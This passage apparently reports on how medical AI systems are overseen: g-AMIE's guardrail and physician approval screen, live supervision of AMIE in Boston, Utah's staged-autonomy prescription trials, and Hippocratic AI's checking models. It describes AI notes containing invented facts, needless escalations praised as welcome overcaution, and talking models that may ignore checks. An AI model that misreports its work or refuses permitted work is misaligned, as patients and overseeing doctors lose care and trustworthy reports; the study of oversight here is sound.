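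Patients often ask what is wrong, and a model trained to be helpful may answer, so a separate guardrail agent checks every reply before the patient sees it. Its instructions define individual advice and give many examples. The researchers refined these instructions using older AMIE conversations labelled by medical students. If the guardrail agent finds such advice, it rewrites the reply, with at most three attempts per turn to limit the wait. When one actor asked about cancer, g-AMIE replied that it could not give a diagnosis or discuss specific possibilities. The dialogue agent and the guardrail agent both run on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, so they may misjudge the same borderline sentences.

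After the chat, another agent writes a note in a format many doctors use, covering what the patient reported, any measurements or observations, the likely diagnoses, and the plan. It writes these parts in order so that the diagnoses draw on the facts already recorded. It then drafts a message telling the patient the diagnosis and next steps.

The reviewing doctor sees all of this on one screen, which the researchers designed with help from ten outpatient physicians. The transcript is on the left, the note in the middle and the draft message on the right. The doctor can edit the note and the message, and then either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation. This is approval before action, since the patient learns nothing about the diagnosis until a doctor signs off. The doctor can review the case hours after the chat.

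### Sixty cases with actors

Actors from the United States and Canada played the patients in 60 written cases. They played each case three times by text chat, once with g-AMIE and once with a clinician from each of two comparison groups, for a total of 180 consultations. One group was 20 primary care doctors recruited for having no more than five years' experience. The other was ten nurse practitioners and ten physician assistants, who diagnose and treat patients under varying degrees of supervision. Like g-AMIE, all 40 clinicians were not allowed to give advice, and they wrote the same kind of note and message. For half the cases, British guidance does not expect physician assistants to manage the condition on their own.

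Another 20 primary care doctors, with a median of 12 years' experience, then reviewed the notes and messages. They did not know who had taken each history, and the researchers asked them to act as if they were responsible for the patient. Finally, 19 independent doctors rated the conversations, the notes before and after editing, and the reviewers' decisions.

| Result | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Primary care doctors |
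|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations without individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Consultations that definitely contained advice | 0% | 5% | 15% |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Message approved, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Good overall quality after review | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

g-AMIE also asked about more of the warning signs that the case writers considered important, 64.2% of them compared with 40.0% and 51.7% in the human groups. The researchers caution that a good clinician would not be expected to cover every item on such a list. A Gemini model graded the first-choice diagnoses, while doctors supplied the other ratings.

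g-AMIE mostly complied with the ban on advice. Raters saw possible advice in six of its 60 consultations and definite advice in none. One borderline reply told the patient that a more detailed log of blood pressure readings would be helpful. Because the sample was only 60 consultations, the true rate of definite breaches in similar cases could still be as high as 5%. The ratings are also uncertain because only one doctor judged each consultation. When three people labelled 1,309 turns from earlier AMIE conversations for medical advice, their agreement was 80%.

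Vedadi and colleagues reported invented or misremembered facts in the notes at a rate of 12.5% for g-AMIE and between 14.3% and 21% for the human groups. In one case, g-AMIE left out the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen, then gave the absence of that pain as a reason to think gallbladder inflammation less likely. A doctor reading only the note would find the reasoning sound, so the transcript beside it is an important part of the safeguard.

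Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 40% less of a doctor's time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier AMIE study. The saving compared with an ordinary visit may be smaller, because typing is slower than talking. Doctors took slightly longer to review g-AMIE's work than the clinicians' work, probably because g-AMIE's notes were much longer. The doctors said that reading and editing those notes took considerable effort.

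### Clinicians in an unfamiliar job

The comparison favoured g-AMIE in several ways. Its developers built it for this task and refined its instructions, whereas the clinicians received no special training. Doctors learn to test possible diagnoses as they take a history and to tell patients what they think, but in this comparison they had to hold back their conclusions and work entirely by text. The primary care doctors, who are most used to deciding independently, broke the rule against sharing conclusions most often. One of them told an actor playing a pregnant patient with epilepsy that she needed blood tests to adjust her medication, before any reviewer had agreed.

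Clinicians can also break the rule and still give good care. One actor said that her pathology report described a "complete mole" and that she did not know what this meant. A nurse practitioner explained that a molar pregnancy is an abnormal growth that cannot produce a living baby and can be associated with cancer, and told her that a specialist should be monitoring her hormone levels. A patient who already has such a report needs it explained, and a strict ban could leave her frightened until a doctor reviews the case.

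The length of g-AMIE's notes makes the ratings harder to interpret. Vedadi and colleagues found no significant link between length and ratings, but they could not rule out that length affected how complete the notes seemed. Reviewers may also have guessed from the length which notes came from the AI. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the study and employed all its authors. They acknowledge that the design probably underestimates what clinicians can do. The results are therefore weak evidence that g-AMIE takes better histories than a nurse practitioner or doctor working normally.

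That unfairness matters less for judging the oversight itself. Comparing g-AMIE's drafts before and after a doctor edited them is more useful for that.

### What the reviewing doctors changed

The reviewers approved 56 of g-AMIE's 60 messages, many of them after editing. They saw a clinically significant reason to change the plan in half the cases and the message in 45%. They often added tests or directed the patient to more urgent care, and they shortened g-AMIE's text, for example by cutting its explanation of the diagnosis. From a qualitative look at the edits, Vedadi and colleagues report that the reviewers consistently corrected invented facts. The doctors in the inbox simulation did much worse, missing two-thirds of the faulty drafts. The g-AMIE reviewers had the full transcript to check against, but the researchers did not plant a known set of errors.

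The independent doctors were less impressed by the edits. They judged that the reviewers improved g-AMIE's list of diagnoses in four of the 60 cases, made it worse in 13 and made no difference to its quality in 43. They also judged that the reviewers improved the primary care doctors' lists in 12 cases and those of the nurse practitioners and physician assistants in ten. Edits to g-AMIE's plans tended to improve the follow-up advice but make the choice of tests worse.

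Part of this pattern may be regression to the mean, since a very good draft has more room to get worse than to get better. The reviewers and raters may also have disagreed about what a good note looks like, and some edits added safety advice that the ratings did not capture well. The screen also limited the reviewers. In interviews afterwards, they said they wanted more ways to arrange more urgent care or to contact the patient directly, and being able to ask another question might have improved their edits.

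A hospital that tracked only approvals would have missed the problems that independent doctors found in the reviewers' decisions. Reviewers approved 93.3% of g-AMIE's messages, but the independent doctors considered the reviewer's decision appropriate in only 50% of cases. In another 43.3% they thought the reviewer had not edited the message properly, and in the remaining 6.7% there was too little information to send one. Many of these problems were probably minor, because the doctors judged the overall quality poor or worse in only 20% of cases.

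### A physician watching every chat in Boston

The first test of AMIE with real patients took place in a primary care clinic at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) describes how adults with an urgent appointment chatted with AMIE up to five days beforehand. AMIE took a history and then listed possible diagnoses for the patient to discuss with the clinician, both of whom could see the list. AMIE also produced a treatment plan, which the researchers hid from both.

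The study dropped the safeguards of the earlier simulation. AMIE could talk about diagnoses, and no doctor approved its words before the patient read them. A physician instead watched each conversation as it happened, through a video call in which the patient shared their screen. The supervisor's own camera and microphone stayed off during the chat, and the supervisor held a safety debrief with the patient at the end. Seven supervisors shared the work, and they had to stop a chat for any of four reasons:

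- an immediate concern that the patient might harm themselves or someone else
- significant distress caused by the conversation with the AI
- potential for clinical harm, in the supervisor's judgement
- a request from the patient to stop

The researchers paused recruitment after the first ten patients to read every transcript and check that the supervision was working, then resumed without making changes. The clinic scheduled 1,452 urgent visits during the study period. Of the patients who agreed to take part, 114 started a chat, 100 finished it, and 98 of those attended their appointment.

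The study excluded pregnant patients, people whose main complaint was about their mental health, and anyone who needed emergency care. Two people with excluded problems still reached the chat because the reason recorded for their visit did not match what they wanted to discuss. A service that relied on the booking record to screen out high-risk patients would also have missed them. Patients also needed a laptop or desktop computer so that the supervisor could watch. About half of those in the analysis were under 50, whereas more than half of the clinic's urgent visits involved people over 60.

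The supervisors never stopped a chat, but on three occasions they spoke to the patient during the chat or at the end of it. One supervisor asked more about the symptoms to rule out an emergency, another clarified when the patient should seek emergency care, and a third corrected AMIE after it described a past operation as upcoming. The Lancet published the study in October 2026, as Schaekermann (2026) announced in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*. Live Well News later reported in *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) that supervisors corrected or added to as many as six chats.

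By the rule of three, the true rate of stops could be as high as 3/100, or 3%. At that rate, a physician would have needed to stop about 44 chats if the clinic had used AMIE for all 1,452 urgent visits. This limit applies only to patients like those enrolled. Halfway through, the researchers switched the underlying model from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because replies had become slow. About half of the chats used each model, so the limit for either one alone is about 6%.

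Counting only the chats that supervisors stopped can also miss mistakes that need a doctor. If all three remarks count as necessary help, the supervisors were needed in 3% of chats, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.6% to 8.5%. The question about a possible emergency is the most important of the three. The patient turned out not to have the condition, but the supervisor was not satisfied that AMIE had ruled it out.

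None of the patients needed to go to an emergency department, so the study did not test whether AMIE would recognise a patient who did. Patients also knew that a physician was watching, which may have discouraged them from arguing with AMIE or pasting in claims from the internet. People using such a system alone at home might behave differently.

### Diagnostic quality in the clinic

Eight weeks after each visit, three physicians who had not seen AMIE's suggestions read the patient's record and settled on a final diagnosis. AMIE had listed that diagnosis, or something very close to it, in 88 of 98 cases (90%). It was among AMIE's first three suggestions in 73 cases (75%) and first in 55 (56%). A diagnostic test confirmed the final diagnosis in 46 cases. In the other 52, it was based on a clinician's judgement, and many of those clinicians had read AMIE's list before the visit. If the list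 influenced what they wrote in the record, AMIE's accuracy in those cases would look better than it was.

Doctors who did not know the source of each plan rated AMIE's and the clinicians' diagnoses as similar in quality, and their treatment plans as similarly safe. They considered the clinicians' plans more practical and better value for money. The clinicians had considerably more information than AMIE because they could examine the patient, read the health record and use AMIE's transcript.

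AMIE's confidence in its diagnoses had no clear relationship to whether they were right. This confidence rose as a conversation went on, even when the final list of diagnoses was wrong. It would therefore be a poor way to choose which cases a doctor reviews.

In 16 of the 60 surveys they returned, the clinicians said they had not had a chance to read the transcript or summary. In the other 44, they found the material helpful for preparation 33 times and somewhat harmful once, and in 57% they thought it had definitely or probably changed what they did in the visit. Some supervisors worried that clinicians might fix on AMIE's suggestions too early, a form of automation bias. The study could not measure this because it had no comparison group of patients who skipped the chat. Alphabet funded this study too.

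### Larger and randomised studies

Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* announces a partnership with Included Health, an American health care provider, for a larger study of AI in online consultations across the United States. Random assignment would provide the comparison that the Boston study lacked.

A large randomised trial has tested PreA, a different history-taking chatbot, which Tao and colleagues studied for signs of copying by doctors. *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint*, a review of such systems, reports that the trial analysed 2,069 participants at two centres in China. Specialists' consultations averaged 3.14 minutes when patients had used PreA without help from staff, compared with 4.41 minutes without PreA. Patients also found it easier to communicate with the specialist. PreA's reports included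 suggested diagnoses and tests, but each patient still saw a specialist, who could question them directly. The trial is good evidence that such a chatbot can save doctors time, but it did not test whether a doctor can safely approve an AI's conclusions without seeing the patient.

Google's other recent work on AMIE mostly concerns its capabilities. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists assessed records from real patients with or without AMIE's help, in random order, and specialists judged the results. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* found that AMIE's plans over several simulated visits were no worse than those of primary care doctors. *AMIE, our research medical AI system, demonstrates real-time clinical video consultation capabilities* (Palepu, 2026) introduced a version for live video, also in simulated settings.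 Each of these adds to the tasks that AMIE might take on and to the kinds of errors that a supervising doctor would have to recognise.

### Good diagnoses and good supervision

An AI can score well on diagnosis even if its supervisor contributes nothing. If the reviewers in the simulation had approved every g-AMIE draft unread, the independent doctors would probably have rated its lists of diagnoses slightly higher, since the reviewers' edits made more lists worse than better. But patients would not have received the reviewers' corrections of invented facts or their advice to seek urgent care. The simulation shows that an AI can usually withhold its conclusions until a doctor has seen them, and that reviewing a case can take less time than conducting the consultation, but it does not show that the review makes patients safer.

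The Boston study shows that physicians can watch an AI's conversations with real patients and add something when they see a problem. It provides little information about how reliably they would catch a dangerous reply, because 100 chats with screened patients produced few serious tests of their attention. A supervisor who missed a subtle error would have recorded the same result as one who had no error to find. Live watching also required one physician during each patient's chat and another clinician during the visit, so it used more clinical time than ordinary care unless the visit became much shorter.

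A clinic could replace the live supervisor with the approval screen to save that time, but the Boston results do not directly support this. Patients in Boston heard possible diagnoses immediately, and the doctors in the simulation never dealt with a real patient. To test the approval screen properly, researchers would have to use it in a clinic, independently check a sample of cases and count the harmful errors that the doctors had approved.

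## Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals

In January 2026, an AI system from the American company Doctronic began renewing prescriptions for patients in Utah. At first a doctor approves each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy, but the company's agreement with the state provides for dropping that step later. This approach, called staged autonomy, reduces human review in planned steps as evidence of safe performance builds up. Utah's trial could eventually help show whether removing a doctor's approval is safe, which the AMIE studies could not. In August 2026 doctors were still approving every renewal, so the results so far come from supervised use with real patients. Doctronic's own doctors did the reviewing.

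### What Utah agreed to waive

The trial takes place in a regulatory sandbox, a time-limited scheme in which a regulator waives or adapts specific rules for a supervised trial. Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 to run one. According to the Office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the agency that regulates the field must also sign any waiver. For medicine, that is usually the Division of Professional Licensing.

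The Office, the Division and Doctronic signed a twelve-month agreement in October 2025. The state published the signed text under its old heading, as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). It relaxes three kinds of state law:

- **Licensing.** Practising medicine without a licence is normally unlawful. The Division will not enforce this against Doctronic when its AI renews a Utah resident's existing prescription under the agreement.
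- **Telehealth.** Anyone who treats patients remotely normally has to take and document a history. The AI counts as doing so if it follows an agreed interview, and it is exempt from the duty to keep medical records and make them available to the patient.
- **Professional conduct.** The Division will not discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal that the AI decided, as long as the doctor has no direct contact with the patient or another provider.

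The Office tells patients in its FAQ that a licensed doctor's name is on every renewal and that the licensing standards for responsible clinicians are unchanged. This is hard to reconcile with the waiver for named prescribers, in which the Division gave up some of its power to discipline the doctor named on the prescription. Patients who are harmed can still sue, because the agreement preserves every legal remedy.

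Utah cannot waive federal law. But the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press article *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

The waivers do not cover Doctronic's other services, which include a free public chatbot and video visits with doctors. Outside testers reported weaknesses in Doctronic's AI under hostile use. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy responded in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that the trial's guardrails substantially limit the likelihood of harm to typical users.

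### A renewal from start to finish

Metformin is one of the 192 drugs on the agreement's list, so a patient with type 2 diabetes could use the service to renew it. Her request would go through these steps:

1. Doctronic tells her that she is dealing with generative AI, how it will use and share her data, and how to complain to the Office. She has to acknowledge this before she can continue.
2. She opens a free account, and an outside company confirms her identity.
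3. She photographs her pill bottle or an old label. Software reads the drug and dose and matches the name to her identity.
4. The system queries Surescripts, a national network that holds prescription histories. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, it escalates the case to a clinician licensed in Utah.
5. The AI interviews her in eight parts: the exact drug and how she takes it, the condition it treats, whether it is working, side effects, interactions with other drugs and supplements, recent changes in her health and monitoring tests, allergies, and related symptoms.
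6. The AI applies clinical guidelines and either approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or escalates the case to a doctor. In stage one, a doctor also checks each approved renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.

Doctronic's own description, *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program*, adds that the system screens for interactions and allergies using First Data Bank, a drug database. The patient can ask for a doctor at any point. The pharmacist can see that an AI produced the renewal and can refer it to a Doctronic doctor. A language model also reviews every conversation for errors.

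The list of drugs includes vitamins, painkillers, antidepressants, contraceptives and drugs that prevent blood clots. It excludes controlled substances, which the law restricts because people may misuse them. The AI may not start a new drug or change a dose. After a limited number of renewals, the patient must see a clinician in person or remotely. The Office has since removed flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms, and butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills.

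Surescripts has a record of the drugs the metformin patient has received but no reliable record of her laboratory results, so the AI asks her about monitoring tests and has to rely on her answer. If last week's kidney test was poor and she does not know it, the AI can follow every step correctly and still renew a dose that is too high. A doctor who reviews only the information the AI has gathered can make the same mistake.

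Doctronic must tell the Office every month how many requests its AI accepted and denied, how many of each a doctor reviewed, and how often the doctor agreed. It must also pass on complaints, anonymised excerpts from a random sample of cases, and any adverse health outcome it learns of. The agreement contains no general requirement to contact patients afterwards, and a patient who ends up in hospital may never tell Doctronic, so patients may have been harmed even in a month with no reported harm.

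### Three stages and no pass marks

In stage one, which covers the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews every decision before a renewal goes to the pharmacy (approval before action). In stage two, which covers the next 1,000, the renewal goes straight to the pharmacy and a doctor reviews every decision afterwards (retrospective review). In stage three, doctors review 5–10% of renewals each month, analyse escalated cases every quarter and assess the system's performance once a year.

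The agreement lists "benchmarks" for each stage. In stage one, Doctronic has to measure the share of requests that the AI approves, how often the AI and doctors agree, and the share of prescriptions that reach the pharmacy. Stage two adds the rates at which patients and pharmacists ask for a doctor. Stage three adds patient satisfaction and speed. The agreement sets no numerical threshold for any of these measures, so it does not specify what result would keep the system in stage one.

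Read literally, the signed text lets the 251st patient receive a renewal that no doctor has approved, however badly the first 250 cases went. In practice, the Office can impose extra safeguards or end the agreement at any time, and the state has since made its approval a condition of reaching stage two. But without a published threshold, outsiders can't tell in advance which results would count as failure. The Office could also decide that a disappointing agreement rate was good enough after seeing it, a risk that researchers avoid in clinical trials by fixing their criteria beforehand.

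The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's FAQ describes a numerical agreement rate as the usual condition for lighter review. Another Utah trial, of Legion Health's AI for renewing psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants, has this condition. A page from the Office gives the requirements as more than 98% agreement over the first 250 requests (at most four disagreements) and more than 99% over the next 1,000 (at most nine).

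A pass mark like Legion's is useful but imperfect. An agent with a true agreement rate of 97% would still pass the 250-request test about 13% of the time by chance. An agent can also pass because reviewers don't check carefully, and a company that employs its own reviewers has an incentive to tolerate this.

The state has changed the rule for leaving stage one. Doctronic's drugs now advance in groups, and each group needs 250 filled prescriptions and the Office's approval. This is an improvement because, under the old rule, the 250 cases could have been mostly blood pressure pills and allergy sprays, with only a handful involving anticoagulants, which can cause dangerous bleeding. The agreement lists nine classes of drugs. If those are the groups, the whole list would need 2,250 prescriptions to reach stage two. Even then, the evidence on serious harm would be limited for any one group, because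 250 cases without serious harm are compatible with a true rate of up to 1.2%.

The new rule counts prescriptions, while the signed agreement counts patients. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle says many patients return for a second or third drug, so 250 prescriptions may cover considerably fewer than 250 people.

Under the agreement, Doctronic uses clinical outcomes to train the AI further and updates its safety settings while evidence is still accumulating, but these changes do not restart the count.

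Accounts conflict on how many cases are checked in stage two. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, based on interviews with the company's founders and the Office's director in August 2026, puts it at 10%. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a summary by the law firm Dinsmore, also describes sampling of about 10%, after the first 250 renewals in each drug class. But the signed agreement requires doctors to review every stage-two decision, and the changes listed in the Office's FAQ do not alter this requirement. Full review is therefore the better-supported account. The 10% figure may come from stage three or from a written amendment, which the Office's director can approve.

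Suppose five of the 1,000 patients in stage two received a dangerous renewal. Doctors who reviewed every case could catch all five, but a random 10% sample would include none of them about 59% of the time.

### The first five months

Before the trial, Doctronic's main evidence was a study, co-written by its founders, of 500 urgent-care telehealth consultations. The AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. The patients in that study had new complaints, and planning treatment for those is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a long-term drug.

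In May 2026, Utah published results for the first five months of renewals. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* and Fierce Healthcare report the results as percentages, shown below as numbers per 100 requests.

| AI's decision | Reviewing doctors' judgement | Requests out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Renew (72) | First doctor agreed | 66 |
| | First doctor wanted more information, second doctor accepted the renewal | 4 |
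| | Neither doctor accepted the renewal as it stood | 2 |
| Escalate (28) | Escalation was appropriate | 19 |
| | Escalation was overly cautious | 9 |

The first reviewer agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations to renew. The 97% figure is the share that at least one of two doctors accepted. A second doctor reviewed only the cases in which the first had asked for more information, so the second review could only raise the agreement rate. Second doctors objected to 3% of all recommendations. If they had reviewed every case and objected to 9%, as the first doctors did, the additional 6% would have been recommendations that the first doctors had accepted. Both doctors would then have agreed with the AI in 85% of cases.

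The choice between these figures could decide whether a system advances. Neither figure would meet Legion's requirement of more than 98%, but with a pass mark of 95%, Doctronic would fail on the first doctor's judgement (91%) and pass after the second look (97%). An agreement therefore needs to set both a pass mark and a rule for counting disagreements.

Doctors who disagreed with a recommendation to renew wanted further information, such as laboratory results. This points to the same gap as the metformin example, although the renewals were not necessarily wrong and most of these patients may have been fine. The results also cannot show how often the reviewers overlooked a problem, because nobody gave them cases with known errors.

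Neither news report gives the number of patients, so it is hard to judge how precise the percentages are. The 95% confidence interval for the 91% figure would be roughly 86% to 94% with 250 requests, for example, and roughly 82% to 96% with 100.

About three months into the trial, the Office said it had received no reports of serious safety incidents. Doctronic had used a published scale of medical risk to grade the cases in which its AI and its doctors disagreed, and the grades ranged from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". The Office's status page does not give the number of cases in each grade. In all of these cases, a doctor had the chance to intervene before the patient received the drug.

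Doctronic's own doctors made the judgements behind all these figures, and the company analysed the disagreements. The state has started an independent review. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, an undated set of slides for the medical board, lists outside validation of the reported data among the improvements to the trial. It also states that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. That would be encouraging if the reviewers had independently judged a representative set of cases, but the published percentages are not enough to check the claim.

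The AI escalated 28 of every 100 requests to a doctor, and the doctors thought nine of those escalations were unnecessary. The Office wrote that for a new system "overcaution is appropriate and welcome". Doctronic's other co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more. That would spare some patients a wait, but it could also let through some of the 19 cases that did need a doctor. The Office claims in its FAQ that its agreements give companies nothing to gain from escalating less. Yet each escalation uses a doctor's time, and Dinsmore puts the patient's fee at $4 per renewal.

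If the system reached stage three and performed as it did in these five months, doctors would see far fewer cases. Out of 1,000 requests, they would handle the 280 that the AI escalated and review between 36 and 72 of the 720 that it renewed. About 22 of the 720 renewals would be ones that neither of two doctors would accept without more information. A 10% sample would include about two of these 22, and doctors might not review them until weeks after the patients had collected their pills.

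### The medical board asks for a suspension

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the Office recommending that it suspend the trial immediately. The board, which advises the state on licensing doctors, had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. It argued that a renewal is a clinical decision because a doctor has to consider whether the dose still suits the patient, whether side effects or interactions have appeared and whether the drug still works. It added that patients who keep renewing without this assessment can stay on poor treatment for months or years.

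The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the directors of the Office and the Division wrote that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that it included many of their suggestions. They noted that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter, and they objected that the board had not acted in a public meeting. They said they were continuing the trial mainly because a doctor still reviewed every renewal, so it already met the standard of care.

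That reason supports continuing stage one, but it is irrelevant to whether stage two would be safe. The board's objection applies mainly to the later stages, when patients would receive drugs before any doctor had looked at their case.

The board's description of a renewal is also somewhat idealized. In many clinics, a doctor covering for a colleague works through a queue of requests with little time for each. A fair test would compare the AI's renewals with renewals made under those conditions. The agreement does not provide for a comparison group, so even a successful trial would not show whether Doctronic's patients did better or worse than they would have otherwise. The Office acknowledged on its status page that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

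Relations between the Office and the board have since improved. They formed a joint working group, and board members now give feedback on new proposals. The state's slides mention about 40 such proposals.

### Should the AI see the patient's health record?

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated 6 May, addresses the problem of missing information. A health record may contain recent kidney and liver tests, blood pressure readings, new diagnoses, a pregnancy or a hospital letter explaining that a doctor stopped the drug, but a pharmacy record contains little of this. The memorandum accepts that the missing information matters most in long-term illness, which the trial is meant for.

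The Office decided that Doctronic should recommend either obtaining the patient's record or holding a free telehealth appointment before renewing a prescription, and should note the patient's reason for declining. It had also considered requiring one of these steps or leaving the trial as it was.

Its strongest argument was that other ways of renewing a prescription also rely on limited information. Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency supply of many drugs for up to 30 days, or the quantity last dispensed, without the prescriber's authorisation. Telehealth companies also renew long-term drugs for patients they have never met. A strict requirement could exclude people without a regular doctor, who may benefit most and who make up 22.1% of Utah adults, according to the memorandum. It also cites an estimate linking 125,000 American deaths a year to patients not taking their medicines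 as prescribed.

These points are weaker than they appear. People without a regular doctor could have met the strict requirement through the free appointment, so it would have excluded only those who also declined the appointment. The estimate of deaths covers every reason people don't take their medicine, and the trial has not measured how many people it helps to keep taking theirs.

The memorandum also plays down the value of records, arguing that the drug list already excludes medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the list includes metformin, for which the memorandum says kidney tests are relevant, and chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug for which it proposes a blood test. The memorandum also relies on doctors reviewing every renewal in stage one, a safeguard that the trial is designed to remove.

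For some drugs, the Office went beyond a recommendation and proposed specific requirements. The AI would have to ask about bleeding, neurological symptoms, new medicines and planned procedures before each renewal of the anticoagulants apixaban and rivaroxaban, or of clopidogrel, which also prevents clots. If a patient reported any of these, the case would go to a doctor. Patients would start with a 30-day supply, see a doctor at about 90 days and need up-to-date laboratory results on file. The proposals do not name ticagrelor, a similar drug on Doctronic's list. Patients taking the steroid prednisone long term would need to see a doctor at 60 days and every three months afterwards.

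The memorandum also dealt with liability. Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company could not be held liable for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The Office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals in the trial. The Office's FAQ now states that companies may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm and must carry insurance or insure themselves. The slides for the medical board list clearer liability terms and better access to records among the trial's improvements, but give no details.

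### First prescriptions for acne

In October 2026, Utah added three more companies. August AI will renew existing prescriptions, and Expect Fitness will assess women with pelvic floor problems and design exercise plans for them. Neither had started by 8 October, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). The third, Nolla Health, uses AI to diagnose acne and issue a patient's first prescription. Vaidya (2026) reported in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* that all three could eventually provide treatment without human review.

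Nolla's system is more tightly restricted than Doctronic's. It uses photographs of the face and structured questions to choose from treatment plans that clinicians have approved in advance. It can prescribe only creams and other skin treatments, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. Fixed rules block or escalate patients who are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who have severe acne. Acne is a sensible place to test first prescriptions by AI because a wrong acne cream is usually easier to correct than a wrong anticoagulant, though having the AI diagnose patients adds a new source of error.

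The three trials with published stages compare as follows.

| | Doctronic | Legion | Nolla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Renewing common drugs | Renewing psychiatric drugs | First prescriptions and refills for acne |
| Approval before action | 250 patients, now 250 prescriptions per drug group | 250 requests | 100 patients |
| Retrospective review | 1,000 patients | 1,000 requests | 500 patients |
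| Agreement rate required | None in the signed agreement | Above 98%, then above 99% | At least 95% |

Accounts differ on how Nolla's prescriptions are reviewed. ASCO AI in Oncology describes one doctor approving each prescription in stage one, daily reviews in stage two and weekly samples in stage three. The Office's FAQ describes two independent doctors approving each prescription, then weekly reviews, then monthly samples of at least 10%. The FAQ presents these stages as applying to Utah's sandbox in general, so Nolla's terms may differ.

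To leave stage one, a system must also have no missed "hard stops", which are cases where it should have blocked a prescription but did not. This is a better test than agreement alone because it measures the errors most likely to cause harm. The FAQ requires that any severe adverse event or critical system failure be reported to the state within 24 hours. Doctors must then resume checking every prescription, a rule that Doctronic's signed agreement lacks.

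Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its AI's recommendations in real cases, just above the required 95%. Nolla's chief medical adviser is also on the team of doctors overseeing the trial, so the reviewers may not be independent of the company, even if they are independent of each other.

The state is trying to address this with outside evaluators, according to *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026). Approved third parties will vet new proposals. Technical auditors and academic health organisations will examine anonymised decision logs and test the guardrails. If they also re-review a random sample of approved cases without seeing the company doctors' verdicts, Utah will have its first independent estimate of how many errors those doctors miss.

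### After the first year

Doctronic's twelve months ended in October 2026. The company could ask the Office for an extension, but the FAQ records no decision on one. Without an extension, Doctronic had 30 days to submit a final report covering any harm to patients and any legal action. The latest published results are from stage one. They show that an AI can gather enough information for a doctor to accept most renewals, but they include no cases in which a patient received a drug on the AI's decision alone.

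Other states may follow Utah. Texas, Arizona and Delaware also have sandboxes, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy, and Doctronic has spoken to regulators in Arizona. The firm suggests that a dispute like Utah's with its medical board could arise in those states, where it is unsettled who oversees clinical AI. In Congress, Senator Ted Cruz has proposed a federal sandbox that would let AI developers obtain waivers of federal rules for up to ten years, compared with a maximum of three years, including extensions, for Utah's trials.

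## Testing AI agents that telephone patients

Nobody can approve each sentence of a phone call before the patient hears it, so developers of calling agents rely on automatic checks during the call and on tests before release. Hippocratic AI, an American company, has published results from an unusually large test programme. Its agents remind patients of appointments, prepare them for procedures and ask about symptoms after they leave hospital, but they don't diagnose. Bhimani (2025), the company's chief medical officer, wrote in *Real World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare (RWE-LLM)* that over 95% of patient calls can run on "auto-pilot".

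### One model talks and others check

The company's system, Polaris, uses one language model to talk to the patient and several others to check specific matters, such as medication, laboratory results, privacy and whether the call needs a human. Mukherjee, Gamble and colleagues (2024) explained the original design in *Polaris*. Suppose a doctor has prescribed a man with heart failure 40 mg of the water pill Lasix twice a day, but he tells the agent he takes 80 mg once a day. The daily total is right, so a model trained mainly for friendly conversation might accept his answer.

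Speech recognition software turns his words into text, which goes to the talking model and the specialists. One part of the medication specialist detects that he mentioned a drug, and another compares his answer with the prescription. The specialist returns a structured message, and ordinary program code turns it into a task for the talking model. The agent might then ask him when he takes the pills and remind him of the prescribed schedule.

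In this design, a specialist objects by sending the talking model an instruction, which the talking model may fail to follow. The developers listed this as a difficulty, along with false alarms and conflicting instructions from different specialists. For some checks, the talking model waits for the specialist before it replies. For others, it replies without waiting and the specialist's message affects a later reply, so the patient may already have heard something wrong.

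The company has since added more checks. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues, 2026) describes more than thirty checking models, some of which can make the system pause and verify before a sensitive action. Another check queries the scheduling system to confirm that an appointment the agent has booked exists. But callers expect quick answers. The newest version, announced on 2 November 2026, responds in 278 milliseconds (Pennic, 2026, *Hippocratic AI Unveils Polaris 6 Ultra to Deliver Real-Time Bedside Intuition*), leaving little time for checks before the agent speaks.

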